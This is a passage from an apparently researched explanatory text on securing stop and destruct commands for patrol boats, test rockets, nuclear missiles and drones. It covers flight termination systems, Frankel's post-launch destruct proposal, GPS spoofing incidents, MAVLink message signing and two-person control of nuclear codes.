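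A boat can check on its own how long it has heard nothing. If headquarters sends a short authenticated message at every listening time, the boat can count the ones it misses. Suppose it pauses after missing six in a row, which takes three days. If the three silent boats lost contact on day 12, they would pause on day 15, a week before anyone could reach them. They would receive the new minister's stop order on day 22, and would then need a resume order with full proof before going back to work.

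Under this rule, an enemy could pause boats by jamming them for three days. That might be tolerable in peacetime, but in a war the limit would have to be longer. With a limit of ten days, the three boats would keep intercepting ships until day 22, just as they would without the rule.

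## Protecting destruct commands for rockets and missiles

A rocket that has veered towards a town cannot pause and wait for better proof of a doubtful order, as a patrol boat can, and the only way to stop it is to wreck it. Rockets flown from US test ranges therefore often carry a flight termination system, which ends the flight on command. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), a rulebook that the ranges share, requires termination to be irrevocable, so a false command does permanent damage.

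The method of termination depends on the vehicle, but the aim is always to bring the wreckage down in a small area, away from people. On a solid-fuel rocket, an explosive charge usually splits the motor case, so the pressure drops and the thrust ends. On a liquid-fuel rocket, the system shuts down the engines and may also burst the tanks to scatter the propellant. A drone may only need to move its control surfaces so that it can no longer glide.

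### From the safety officer's switch to the charge

The command passes through these steps:

1. A range safety officer watches the vehicle's position on a display. If it leaves its permitted limits, the officer operates a switch to arm the system and another to destroy the vehicle.
2. Equipment on the ground turns the switch positions into a radio message, and a transmitter sends it. A monitor at the transmitting antenna decodes the signal and reports back to the officer that the right command went out.
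3. Antennas on the vehicle pass the signal to two receivers, each with its own power source.
4. A receiver accepts a command to terminate only if it has already accepted a command to arm. It then sends an electrical signal through a safety device, which keeps the charge from going off during ground work.
5. The signal fires the charge.

The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) describes how destruct commands were sent at Cape Canaveral, where the officer could use transmitters from Florida to Antigua and Newfoundland. A command took 262 milliseconds to get through without security. With security, it took 1,060 milliseconds for uncrewed vehicles and 2,033 for crewed ones. A rocket flying at 2 kilometres a second covers about half a kilometre in the shortest of these times and about 4 kilometres in the longest.

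The ranges also rely on transmitters of up to 10 kilowatts to overpower interference, because an FM receiver locks on to the strongest signal it receives. This works well against stray noise but does not authenticate the sender.

### Tones and secret patterns

The simplest system sends a short sequence of audio tones. Tow (2011), a NASA project manager, compares it to FM radio in the presentation *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*. Range staff know the equipment well, and tones tend to survive interference slightly better than digital messages. But the council publishes the tone logic in its standard, and anyone with a powerful enough transmitter on the right frequency could send a valid command, on purpose or by mistake.

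The "high-alphabet" system instead uses a pattern of 11 characters, each sent as tones. For secure flights, the US National Security Agency (NSA) assigns the pattern, and staff load it into the vehicle and the ground equipment with special devices. Tow describes the system as "secure but not encrypted". Anyone who hears the pattern can copy it, so it works like a one-time code. Range staff therefore never broadcast the real arm and destruct patterns before launch, and they check the radio link with a harmless test command. This means they first transmit the real destruct command when they need to destroy the vehicle.

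The NSA told the Range Commanders Council's study team that the high-alphabet system would be adequate for the near future if staff followed the official handling rules. It considered plain tones adequate only for payloads with no role in national security. The study found the handling rules cumbersome and unmanageable in practice. The NSA recommended replacing both systems with a single one that relied more on cryptography and less on procedure.

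### The losses of 1999 and 2001

By then, a destruct receiver had already acted on a termination command that nobody in charge of the flight had sent. It was aboard a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, which crashed in March 1999. According to the usual account, staff at a range in Nevada accidentally caused the crash while testing their own transmitter, whose signal reached the aircraft over California. Tow also calls the termination "inadvertent".

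It was still a false acceptance. The staff in Nevada had genuine equipment and sent a valid command, but they had no authority over that aircraft. The receiver could not detect this because the command did not identify the sending range or the intended aircraft. After the crash, the Air Force asked for an investigation into encrypting destruct commands, and the council's study began in April 2000.

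The other loss, of a Strategic Target System rocket in November 2001, is harder to classify. Tow lists it as inadvertent too, as do Tow and Arce (2008) in *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results*, but neither presentation gives a cause or mentions an attack. "Inadvertent" suggests that nobody meant to destroy the rocket. The loss was a false acceptance, like the Global Hawk's, if the rocket picked up a stray signal, but not if a part failed on board or an officer with authority over the flight pressed the wrong switch. The study was already more than half finished, so the loss can't have prompted it, though it may have helped to keep the work going.

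### The encrypted system

The Enhanced Flight Termination System sends a digital message many times a second. In the format proposed in 2002, each 64-bit message uses 16 bits to identify the range, 4 to identify the transmitter and 20 to identify the vehicle. Another 12 bits hold a counter, 6 carry the command, and the remaining 6 are for checking the link and the user's own purposes.

The ground equipment scrambles all 64 bits of the message with a secret key, using Triple DES encryption, and the receiver unscrambles them with the same key. The receiver then checks that the range, transmitter and vehicle numbers, which total 40 bits, are the ones it expects. A message made without the key unscrambles into random bits, so it has about 1 chance in 2^40 (1.1 trillion) of matching all 40. At 25 messages a second, a forger would need about 1,400 years on average to succeed. The encryption is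 there to prevent forgery rather than to keep the command secret, since, as the study points out, a missile's explosion is obvious.

The vehicle number should prevent another accident like the Global Hawk's, even if two ranges hold the same key. The counter prevents anyone from recording a command and reusing it, so staff can broadcast the real commands in tests before launch.

| Threat | Plain tones | High-alphabet | Encrypted |
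|---|---|---|---|
| Another range sends a command by mistake | Receiver obeys | Receiver refuses unless the patterns match | Receiver refuses |
| An enemy forges a command | Receiver obeys | Receiver refuses while the pattern is secret | Receiver refuses while the key is secret |
| An enemy replays a recording | Receiver obeys | Receiver obeys if the recording has the real pattern | Receiver refuses an old count |
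| An enemy jams the link | Only transmitter power helps | Only transmitter power helps | Only transmitter power helps |

The new receivers did not have to be heavier. In its design criteria, the council asked for receivers of no more than 18 ounces (about 510 grams), because they had to fit where the old ones went. Most of the extra burden comes from the keys. Tow and Arce explain that staff need training and have to store the receivers, encryption units and key loaders in locked cabinets or controlled rooms. NASA staff also need headquarters to approve their plans before testing a receiver, even for a routine functional check.

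Encryption also makes messages more fragile, because one wrong bit scrambles everything the receiver decodes, so the designers added 60 bits for correcting errors. By March 2011, according to Tow, the system had been through about 80 ground and flight tests without a failure. Eighty straight successes show with 95 percent confidence only that a system works at least 96 percent of the time. The council's standard requires 99.9 percent at the same confidence, and showing that by trials alone would take about 3,000 straight successes. In practice, the ranges rely on design rules and rigorous testing of each component.

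None of this helps against jamming, and a common fail-safe can make jamming more harmful. Some receivers automatically arm themselves and terminate the flight if they lose the ground signal for longer than a set time. That is reasonable for a vehicle that could reach a town, but it means an enemy with a jammer could destroy the vehicle without knowing any code. Engineers can wire the two receivers together so that neither acts until both have lost the signal, which protects against a broken receiver but not against a jammer.

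The first flight with production equipment came in July 2010, more than 11 years after the Global Hawk crashed. The 2025 edition of the Range Commanders Council's standard drops the high-alphabet system, which was meant to improve on plain tones. It keeps plain tones, the least secure of the three systems, alongside the encrypted one.

### When the rocket decides for itself

An autonomous termination system needs no command from the ground. Engineers load it with limits before launch, and during the flight it checks the rocket's position and speed against them and destroys the rocket if it goes outside them. The US Air Force required launches from its ranges to move to autonomous termination by 1 October 2025. But the council's standard, published four months before that date, requires specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range before an autonomous system can replace the command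 link. An autonomous system may also fly alongside a command link.

If there is no command link, nobody can forge a command. An enemy can still try to give the rocket a false position by imitating satellite navigation signals. The standard therefore requires at least two independent tracking sources. One of them can be an inertial system, which calculates position from the rocket's own movements and needs no radio. Somebody could also tamper with the limits before launch, so staff must be able to check the loaded software and settings remotely.

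The drawback is that nobody can overrule the limits after liftoff. If an engineer has entered them wrongly, the system may destroy a healthy rocket or let a dangerous one fly on, even if an officer spots the mistake. This risk is usually acceptable for a rocket, though it would not be for a boat that patrols for weeks. A launch lasts minutes, so an officer has little time to improve on well-tested limits, and the government is very unlikely to change during the flight.

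### Why armed nuclear missiles have no destruct command

A safety officer can destroy a missile on a test flight, but not the same missile when it carries nuclear warheads. Frankel (1990), a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out this difference in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. Frankel wrote that an officer had come within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile during a test. If a crew had launched an armed Trident II without permission, nobody could have stopped it.

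In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of its own nuclear weapons involved in an accident that might lead to a detonation. Frankel asked former officials and searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors, but found no official study of how to do this once a missile was in flight.

General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, reportedly opposed destruct devices on its missiles because the Soviet Union might learn how to trigger them. The Air Force had the same fear about recall codes for bombers. The danger is greater for missiles because a false destruct command would destroy the missile, while a bomber crew tricked into turning back can set out again.

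### Frankel's proposal

Frankel thought that engineers could overcome this objection. His system would work as follows:

1. **Detection.** Radars, satellites or sensors near the silos report every launch to a control centre.
2. **Decision.** Only people with authority to order a launch can declare one unauthorised. If authority to launch passes down the chain of command, authority to destroy passes to the same level. Below that level, launching and destroying are separate jobs.
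3. **Code.** Each missile holds a random 32-bit number, and the control centre has a copy. To destroy the missile, the centre sends the number by satellite. Because the numbers are random, an enemy who learns one gains no clue to the others.
4. **Limited attempts.** The missile listens only briefly, for long enough to rule out an error in transmission.
5. **Split codes.** Two or more centres each hold part of a code, so a spy in one of them cannot destroy anything.
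6. **Proof for the target.** The launching country tells the target country where to look. The warhead then destroys itself far above the earth, perhaps with a very small nuclear explosion, because a country could fake a conventional one.
7. **Disable code.** After a lawful launch, the control centre can send a different code that makes the missile ignore its destruct code. Nobody can reverse this by radio.

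The protection against guessing is strong. A 32-bit number has 4,294,967,296 possible values. If a missile allowed 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of success would be

100 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1 in 43 million

Frankel says only that the probability would be much less than one in a million. If the enemy made 100 attempts on each of 1,000 missiles, the chance of destroying even one would be about 1 in 43,000.

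Any such limit lets somebody block a genuine destruct order by using up the allowed attempts. The target country wants the missile destroyed, so the likelier culprits are the people who launched it without permission. Frankel suggests periodically changing the frequency and the listening time, which would make such blocking harder for outsiders, but perhaps not for a rebel officer who had worked with the system.

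Espionage is harder to prevent, and Frankel accepted that no design could reduce the risk to zero. A spy at one missile field could betray only the codes for that field, but a headquarters that held all the codes would be a much more valuable target. He proposed storing them in separate groups, so that stealing enough to disarm the country would be extremely difficult. But Bundy, Kennedy's former adviser, told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". The disable code was meant to make that assurance possible.

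### Who should hold the disable code?

The disable code answers Power's objection by removing the chance to call off the attack. Frankel would allow the control centre to send it even before the launch order, if the decision to attack later was irrevocable. But leaders can be wrong about the reasons for a decision they regard as final. Suppose a president orders an attack, has the disable code sent, and dies ten minutes later. The successor then learns that the attack was based on a mistake. Even with full legal authority and every destruct code, the successor cannot make the missiles self-destruct.

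Frankel makes an exception for missiles launched on warning, meaning before the enemy's weapons have landed. The control centre would leave the destruct channel open so that leaders could use the flight time to check whether the warning was real. This is sensible, but the channel would then be open when an attacker with stolen codes would most want to use them, so Power's objection still applies to that kind of launch.

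The disable code is also dangerous in the wrong hands. A rebel crew that had it could launch a missile and prevent anyone from destroying it. Under the cost rule, sending the code should need as much proof as a go order, because it removes the last chance to stop. Frankel suggests keeping the disable codes high in the chain of command, even when launch codes have passed to a lower level. That seems right. It means that if an attack has killed the national leaders, a lower commander may be able to launch but not to shut off recall. A planner worried about spies would dislike this, but such a commander is unusually likely to be acting on bad information.

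If the aim is to allow a launch decision to be corrected later, I would make the disable code require both the president, or a lawful successor, and a senior officer who had no part in that decision.

They should send it only when they have evidence that an enemy holds the destruct codes, such as missiles exploding when nobody had ordered them destroyed. They could then disable the rest. A thief with many codes might use them all at once and leave no time for this, but storing the codes in separate groups makes that less likely.

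If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an enemy has stolen some of the codes, and the same chance that leaders will discover during the flight that the launch was a mistake, the destruct channel should stay open. Disabling it on every missile at once would protect part of an attack, but leaders would be unable to call off a mistaken one, which could kill millions of people.

### Reliability and the temptation to launch

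Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were extremely uncomfortable with destruct receivers, mainly because the extra parts might make their missiles less reliable. They still preferred receivers to locks that would stop them from firing without a code from higher command. The loss of the Global Hawk later showed that a receiver can destroy a vehicle without enemy action. But if one missile in 1,000 destroyed itself by accident, a force of 400 would lose fewer than one on average. That seems a small loss compared with having no way to stop an unauthorised launch.

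A more serious worry is that leaders might launch more readily if they believed they could stop the missiles afterward. Frankel mentions that a president might "play chicken" with missiles in flight, but thinks this unrealistic given the history of the previous 40 years. However, he also argues that about 20 extra minutes to assess a warning would make launching on warning more credible, and so a better deterrent; it would be more credible because leaders would be more likely to do it.

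The other side would see the missiles coming and might fire back before they were destroyed, and nobody else could recall the missiles it fired. A message saying that the launch was an accident might not help, because a real attacker could send the same message to delay retaliation. Frankel's visible explosion would confirm the message, but only after the target country had waited for it. His system therefore makes most sense for one or two missiles launched without permission, and much less for a large attack that a president hopes to call off.

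The physicist Richard Garwin wrote about destroying missiles after launch in 1979, before Frankel discussed the idea. Frankel wanted the American and Soviet governments to study it in parallel, but no public source shows that either country later installed such a system. Von Hippel and Costlow were still arguing over the lack of one in 2024. The "inhibit launch" orders that Costlow described work only on a missile that is still in its silo.

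### A lock that expires

Officers in charge of the example fleet might also ask for a disable code in wartime, so that an enemy with stolen keys could not stop the boats. But if the code's effect were permanent, the old minister, expecting to be dismissed on day 12, could send it on day 11. His successor could then not stop any of the 40 boats by radio until they came home.

The boats' disable code can be set to expire, an option missiles lack because they fly for only half an hour, while the boats are at sea for weeks. If the code lasted 48 hours, the 37 boats in contact would accept stop orders again on day 13, and the three silent boats would accept them when they came back into contact on day 22. Renewing the code should take the same proof as an order to resume, including the signature of a duty commander who knows who the minister is. The switch on the hull should keep working throughout.

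## Protecting the command links of uncrewed vehicles

The patrol boats receive their orders by radio, so an enemy who wants to control them or keep their owner from stopping them will probably attack the radio link. News reports tend to call every such attack hijacking, but the word covers at least four kinds of attack, and checking that orders are genuine protects against only one.

| Attack | Does authenticating orders help? | What the vehicle does next |
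|---|---|---|
| Reading the video or reports it sends | No, but encryption does | Carries on as before |
| Jamming the link | No | Follows its instructions for lost contact |
| Forging a command | Yes | Refuses the command, or obeys if it checks nothing |
| Deceiving its satellite navigation | No | Follows genuine orders in the wrong place |

### Drone video in 2009

In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that militants in Iraq and Afghanistan had been watching live video from US drones. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, the US military had discovered this a year earlier, when it captured a militant whose laptop contained drone video. The Pentagon acknowledged the interception, so there is little doubt that it happened, but it is less certain how the militants did it. The newspaper named a cheap program called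 SkyGrabber, but Graham (2009), in *SkyGrabber is for porn not for hacking Predator drones*, replied that the program could not do this.

The drones sent their video unencrypted. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* noted that the US government had known about the weakness since it flew the drones over the Balkans in the 1990s. De Luce (2009), in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*, mentioned a report that senior officers had dismissed the risk in 2004. A defence official quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* said there was no evidence that the militants could jam or take control of the drones.

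Authentication would not have helped, because it does not hide a message. MAVLink signing has the same limit, so PX4's signed messages are still readable. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, a guide to another open-source autopilot, explains that ground stations without the key still receive a vehicle's reports. An enemy who could read a patrol boat's reports would learn where it was and whether it had stopped, so the boats should encrypt their reports.

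### False positions

Satellite navigation receivers work out where they are by timing radio signals from satellites. The US military encrypts its GPS signals, but the civilian ones are open and have no protection against forgery. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, compared the civilian signals to Monopoly money in testimony to a US House subcommittee in July 2012.

A month earlier his team had demonstrated this on a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone, a small helicopter of a type used by police, was hovering at 50 feet when the team, on a hilltop half a mile away, sent false signals that made it appear to be rising. The autopilot corrected by diving, and a safety pilot took over at about 10 feet. The receiver had a standard check for satellite signals that disagree with the others, but the false signals all agreed. The evidence is good, because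 the Department of Homeland Security authorised the test and the team published the work in a robotics journal as *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014).

A real attack would have been harder. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), the manufacturer's aircraft have a mode for flying without GPS, but it was switched off on this one. The drone makers' trade association told the U.S. House of Representatives that the helicopter had been low, stationary and barely protected, and that the team had needed four years to write its software. Humphreys agreed that an ordinary person could not build the equipment, but warned that building it was getting easier.

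The best defence is a receiver that authenticates the satellite signals. The US Defense Department has required one on new military drones since October 2006. A civilian vehicle can check its satellite position against its inertial sensors. Humphreys estimated that a small drone with poor sensors might miss a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, while a larger craft with better sensors might miss one of only 0.1. A slow enough drift could still go undetected. He thought ships might be more exposed than aircraft because they had fewer other radio aids to check against.

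### The drone that landed in Iran

In December 2011 the CIA lost an RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone, over Iran, and Iranian television showed it almost intact. An unnamed Iranian engineer cited in the Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* said his team had replaced the satellite signals with false ones, so that the drone landed in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan.

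American experts doubted Iran's claim that it had hijacked the drone with a GPS hack. They thought Iran would have struggled to find a stealth aircraft, let alone imitate encrypted military signals, and most considered a mechanical fault and a rough landing more likely. Iran replied that a rough landing would have done more damage, though it displayed the drone with the landing gear hidden. Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack ridiculous official says* quoted a senior US official who called the claim "ludicrous". However, a leaked Air Force report described weaknesses in encrypted military GPS.

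WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), a university research group's account of the Texas work, noted that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained the loss. Humphreys did not believe the engineer. Iran certainly had the drone, but the only evidence for how it got it is one anonymous claim, which the US government denied and had its own reasons to deny.

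If the engineer was telling the truth, his team did not need to forge an order to land. The experts said that a drone that lost its link would fly back to base on autopilot, and the false signals would have sent it to the wrong place. Returning home is a common instruction for lost contact, but its reliability depends on the vehicle's navigation.

### Stray drones around the Baltic

In late March 2026, while Ukraine was attacking Russian ports on the Baltic, drones crossed into Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station, and Estonia's security service confirmed it was Ukrainian, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Officials and analysts thought Russian interference with satellite navigation was a likely cause, though small errors can also add up over a flight of up to 1,000 kilometres.

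More incidents followed. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* reports that several drones crashed in Finland, which confirmed that one was Ukrainian. According to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026), a NATO jet shot down a stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia on 19 May, and the incursions helped bring down Latvia's government. In November, Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported that jamming and spoofing from Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, were affecting the drones' routes. A week later, Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) reported at least four more strays in one night.

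Ukraine's foreign ministry and Lithuania's foreign minister say that Russia diverts the drones deliberately. That may be true, but interference meant only to protect a port would also send some drones astray. УНІАН's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in *The Times*, quotes a former Latvian defence official who says that establishing responsibility for an incident can take days. A drone's presence in foreign airspace proves little on its own. For example, the flight of about 20 Russian drones into Poland in September 2025 does not by itself show whether anyone had interfered with their navigation.

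Signed commands would not keep a drone on course if its navigation was wrong, and a boat with a false position could run aground while obeying a genuine order to return to port. An order to pause depends much less on knowing the position, because a boat can use radar to stay clear of other ships. Headquarters should therefore pause a boat whose position looks wrong and recall it only after checking the position.

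### A signed command, field by field

Authentication works against forged commands, but MAVLink signing is off by default. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) notes that without signing, a stranger could open a command line on the vehicle's computer.

With signing on, the sender adds 13 bytes to each message: a link number, a time and a tag. MAVLink's *Packet Serialization* describes the rest of the message. These are the fields that matter most for a recall:

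| Field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| System and component numbers | 8 bits each | Identify the sender |
| Message type | 24 bits | Shows how to read the payload |
| Payload | Up to 255 bytes | Contains the command |
| Link number | 8 bits | Identifies the radio channel |
| Time | 48 bits | Exposes old recordings |
| Tag | 48 bits | Shows that the sender had the key and nobody altered the message |

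The system number identifies the sender rather than the vehicle that should obey. A recall meant only for boat 7 therefore has to name boat 7 in its payload. Nobody without the key can change the 7 to an 8, because the tag covers the payload.

The tag is the first 48 bits that a public formula called SHA-256 produces from the 256-bit secret key and the rest of the message, including the link number and the time.

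An enemy has almost no chance of guessing the correct tag from 281 trillion possible values. Suppose the enemy sends 1,000 guesses a second, and a boat listens for ten minutes every 12 hours. In 30 days the boat receives 36 million guesses, and the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 in 7.8 million.

A key can be far easier to guess if a person made it up. MAVLink allows a key to be computed from a typed phrase. A phrase of eight random lower-case letters has only about 209 billion possible combinations, and an enemy with one recorded message could test them on his own computer, where the boat's limit on failed attempts does not apply. The fleet should therefore use randomly generated keys rather than keys computed from phrases.

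### Replays and wrong clocks

Suppose that at 08:00 headquarters sends a boat an order to pause, and at 20:00 an order to resume. At 21:00 an enemy plays back a recording of the first order. The tag is correct, but the timestamp is earlier than the one on the last message the boat accepted, so the boat discards the recording. If the enemy changes the timestamp, the tag no longer matches. The link number prevents the enemy from replaying the order on another channel, where the boat may not have received a later message.

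The same check can reject genuine orders:

- **The boat's clock runs fast.** A quartz clock that gains 20 seconds in every million would reach MAVLink's one-minute limit in about 35 days.
- **The boat gets a false date.** A MAVLink device without its own clock takes the time from GPS and keeps whichever is later, that time or its stored one. If a false signal gives it a date next year, it will not go back when the true signal returns.
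- **The sender's clock is slow.** A reserve transmitter that has lost its time may send a perfectly genuine stop order with last week's date.
- **Two ground stations use the same link number.** As MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* explains, the vehicle treats them as one sender, so it rejects messages from one that are older than the latest from the other.

If a vehicle's clock runs fast, the ground station can often correct for it by matching the later time in the vehicle's signed messages. A boat that keeps radio silence sends the station no messages, so the station can't make this correction.

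Using the time as the counter still makes succession easier than numbering the orders in sequence. A new minister whose predecessor destroyed the log would not know the last number used and would have to guess one that was high enough. With a time, the new minister needs only an accurate clock. Succession can also fail because MAVLink's standard C software tracks only 16 senders by default, counting each link separately, and rejects any others. It would refuse a successor who was the seventeenth sender, even one with the right key.

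### Blocking a stop order

The standing order stays in force until a countermand arrives, so an enemy can keep the boats intercepting ships just by jamming their command link.

Suppose the new minister repeats a stop order at every listening time, and jamming blocks each boat's reception four times out of five. The chance that a boat misses six in a row is

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

After three days, about 10 of the 37 boats in contact would still be following the old order. Under the fleet's peacetime rule, a boat pauses by itself after missing six authenticated messages in a row, so those ten would stop then too. The wartime limit is ten days, or 20 listening times. At this level of jamming, a boat has only about a 1 percent chance of missing all 20, so an enemy would need to jam almost perfectly to keep many boats working.

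If a patrol boat is designed to pause when it loses contact, the messages it counts as contact must be authenticated. Even with message signing turned on, PX4 accepts unsigned "heartbeats", short messages that devices send to show they are present. If the boat counted these as contact, an enemy could jam its orders and send false heartbeats to keep it from pausing.

An enemy might also control a relay station and pass on routine messages while holding back the stop order. Headquarters can prevent this by repeating the current order in every routine message. The enemy must then either let the stop order through or block every message until the boat pauses by itself.

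### One key or forty

The choice of keys determines how much the enemy gains by capturing a boat and what a successor needs to take over the fleet.

| | One shared key | A key for each boat | Digital signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a captured boat gives away | The means to command the other 39 | The means to forge messages to or from that boat | Nothing that helps to forge an order |
| What a successor must obtain | One key | 40 keys | A private key, or approval from someone the boats already trust |
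| Messages needed to stop the whole fleet | 1 | 40 | 1 |

A shared key is the easiest to hand over but a poor choice for boats that an enemy might board. If each boat has a 2 percent chance of capture during a season, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55 percent

Anyone who holds a PX4 vehicle's memory card can read the key on it, so a single loss could expose the fleet.

Giving each boat its own key limits the damage from a compromised key to one boat, and it adds little work. Forty 32-byte keys total 1,280 bytes and can be handed to a successor in one file. ArduPilot describes a ground station that stores many keys and finds the right one when it connects. A slow radio sending 1,200 bits a second could transmit all 40 stop orders in about 75 seconds, even if each were 280 bytes, the maximum for a signed MAVLink message. But the office that stores the file can lose all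 40 keys at once, and a former minister can withhold one file as easily as one key.

The drawback of signatures is their size. A common kind takes 64 bytes, but MAVLink allows only 6 bytes for its tag, so the designers would have to put the signature in the payload.

With any of these choices, a successor who cannot reach the boats needs help from someone who already has a key. If he can reach them, how easily he can take over depends on the autopilot. ArduPilot lets anyone with a USB cable erase or replace a key without knowing the current one, whereas PX4 checks signatures over USB as well. ArduPilot's rule helps a thief as much as it helps a lawful owner who has the vehicle but not the key.

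PX4 also rejects any change of key while the vehicle is armed, meaning that its motors can run. This keeps a thief who has the key from locking out the owner during a flight. On a patrol boat, the same rule would keep a new minister from replacing the key until the boat shut down its engine, which may be unsafe at sea.

### The link for the example fleet

The boats should use signatures for orders and individual keys for their own reports:

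1. **Signed orders.** Each office on the list of authorised people has its own private keys, and the boats carry the matching public keys. An order names the boat or the whole fleet, the action, and the time of signing.
2. **A separate record for each key.** A boat rejects an order that is no newer than the last one it accepted from the same key. If the old minister dates a message years ahead, he blocks only his own key.
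3. **Different time limits.** A stop order does not expire during the patrol. A resume order, or an order to continue, is valid only if its date is within 24 hours of the boat's clock.
4. **Private reports.** Each boat encrypts and tags its reports with keys that no other boat has.
5. **Checked positions.** A boat compares its satellite position with its inertial sensors and its radar picture of the coast, and pauses if they disagree.

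The time limits mean that a boat with a wrong clock can still be stopped but cannot be restarted. They also mean that when the three silent boats return on day 22, they will accept the stop order that the new minister signed on day 12 and reject an order to continue that an enemy recorded on day 11.

Several attacks remain possible. Jamming can still delay a stop order until the boat pauses by itself, which could take ten days in war. Jamming can also idle the fleet when the government needs it. False satellite signals can make a boat pause, or lead it off course if they drift slowly enough to pass the checks. An enemy could record a stop order and replay it to a boat that had missed both that order and the one lifting it. The boat would sit idle until the minister and the duty commander signed a new resume order. An enemy that captures a boat can use it to send false reports under its name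 until headquarters withdraws the boat's keys.

The signatures also don't protect against someone who steals a private key from an office on shore, which may be easier than capturing a boat.

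## Keeping the codes and keys

The patrol boats check orders with public keys, so the private keys used to sign the orders stay on shore, in ministries, courts and headquarters. Somebody has to make each key, store it, and replace it when its holder leaves. Nuclear forces have long done this with paper and safes, and the people who run the internet's address system do it on camera.

### Sealed codes in a safe

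A sealed authenticator is a one-time code in a tamper-evident packet. DeCosta and Federico (2016), in *Nuclear Nike Launch Authentication Procedures*, a web page of veterans' emails, describe how American crews used them. Federico, a retired Army warrant officer, sets out the steps for units in Europe that held nuclear warheads for Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles:

1. Headquarters sends a group of letters and numbers, which identifies one packet in the unit's safe. Troops called the packets "cookies".
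2. A duty officer opens one lock on the safe, and a sergeant opens the other.
3. Both of them compare the code in the packet with the one in the order.
4. If the codes match, the crew carries out the order. For this missile, that included replacing a safety plug in the warhead with an arming plug.

Federico gives no dates. Charles Everett, who served with a Nike unit in Germany from 1983 to 1985, remembered the same kind of safe, with a different person knowing each combination. DeCosta describes Navy patrol aircraft, also without dates. The navigator and the co-pilot each had the key to one of two padlocks on a metal box. The box held cards that they snapped in half to get at a slip of paper. Both men wrote down the incoming message and checked it.

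These are old memories, but they agree on the two locks. They conflict with the account of a museum volunteer near San Francisco, who told DeCosta that a distant command centre, rather than the launch site, checked the codes. Both accounts could be right, since sites in the United States may have worked differently from those in Europe.

Public sources don't show how often crews routinely received new packets. The emergency procedures of the Joint Chiefs of Staff might settle the matter, but censors removed nearly all of the chapter on authentication and code systems from the released editions of April 1979 and April 1984. Both editions went to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which fits the account in *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) that the NSA issues new launch codes and staff carry them by hand to each base and submarine.

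The 1984 edition also has a chapter on "nuclear termination messages", with its own formats and approving authorities. The chapter's text is missing, but its title suggests that the system included formal orders to end a nuclear attack by 1984. This gives some support to Blair's memory of sealed codes for ending an attack, though not for the disputed early 1960s.

Two people open the packet because anyone who has read the code inside can forge an order with it. A lone officer could read the code and tell his crew that it had just come in by radio, but with two locks he needs an accomplice. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-104* (2013) set strict rules for two-person control around nuclear weapons. In a team of three or more, one person could go out of sight, for example to use a lavatory, but only where he could not reach anything that affected a weapon.

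Requiring two people to accept a stop order makes a crew more likely to reject a genuine one. If each person accepts a genuine recall 95 percent of the time, both accept it only about 90 percent of the time, but at least one accepts it 99.75 percent of the time. A crew could therefore open the packet together but obey a recall when either member accepts it.

### Codes that unlock weapons

A person checks an authenticator and then decides what to do, so a rogue crew can ignore the lack of one. An unlock code prevents this because the machine itself checks the code and will not work without it.

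Locks are harder to manage than packets. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that a technician who opened a weapon to replace its power supply might learn its code, so designers could not give every weapon the same one. But they also wanted a single "universal unlock" that only the president or his legal successors could give. They needed a formula that would turn the universal code into the code for each small batch of weapons but would not work in reverse. American systems now use public-key cryptography for this. Around 1981, about half the American warheads in Europe still had older four-digit code locks, twenty years after work on replacing those locks began.

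A one-time authenticator can't be reused, but an unlock code works until somebody changes the lock. A crew that knows the code can therefore still unlock its weapons after a president orders it not to fire again.

Blair and colleagues argue that this makes a limited nuclear strike hard to keep limited. Normally, a president who orders one releases a code that unlocks only the chosen missiles. But he might also authorise further strikes in case some missiles failed or he lost contact with his forces. He might even release the universal code, which would reach every launch crew and command post.

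The controls do not reset after the first strike. Submarine crews can pause a launch sequence and resume it later without repeating the whole checklist. Ten people control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two of their "votes" are enough to launch. To lock the weapons again, staff must deliver new codes and equipment. This often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines would first need days or weeks to return to port.

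The argument is convincing if the president has released more codes than the first strike needs. If he has released only the selective code, crews still lack the codes for their other missiles. Nobody knows which a president would do, because no country has fought such a war. Relocking also doesn't have to be slow. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that some weapon locks were given codes that staff could change in the field to recover from a false alarm.

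### How many people should hold a key?

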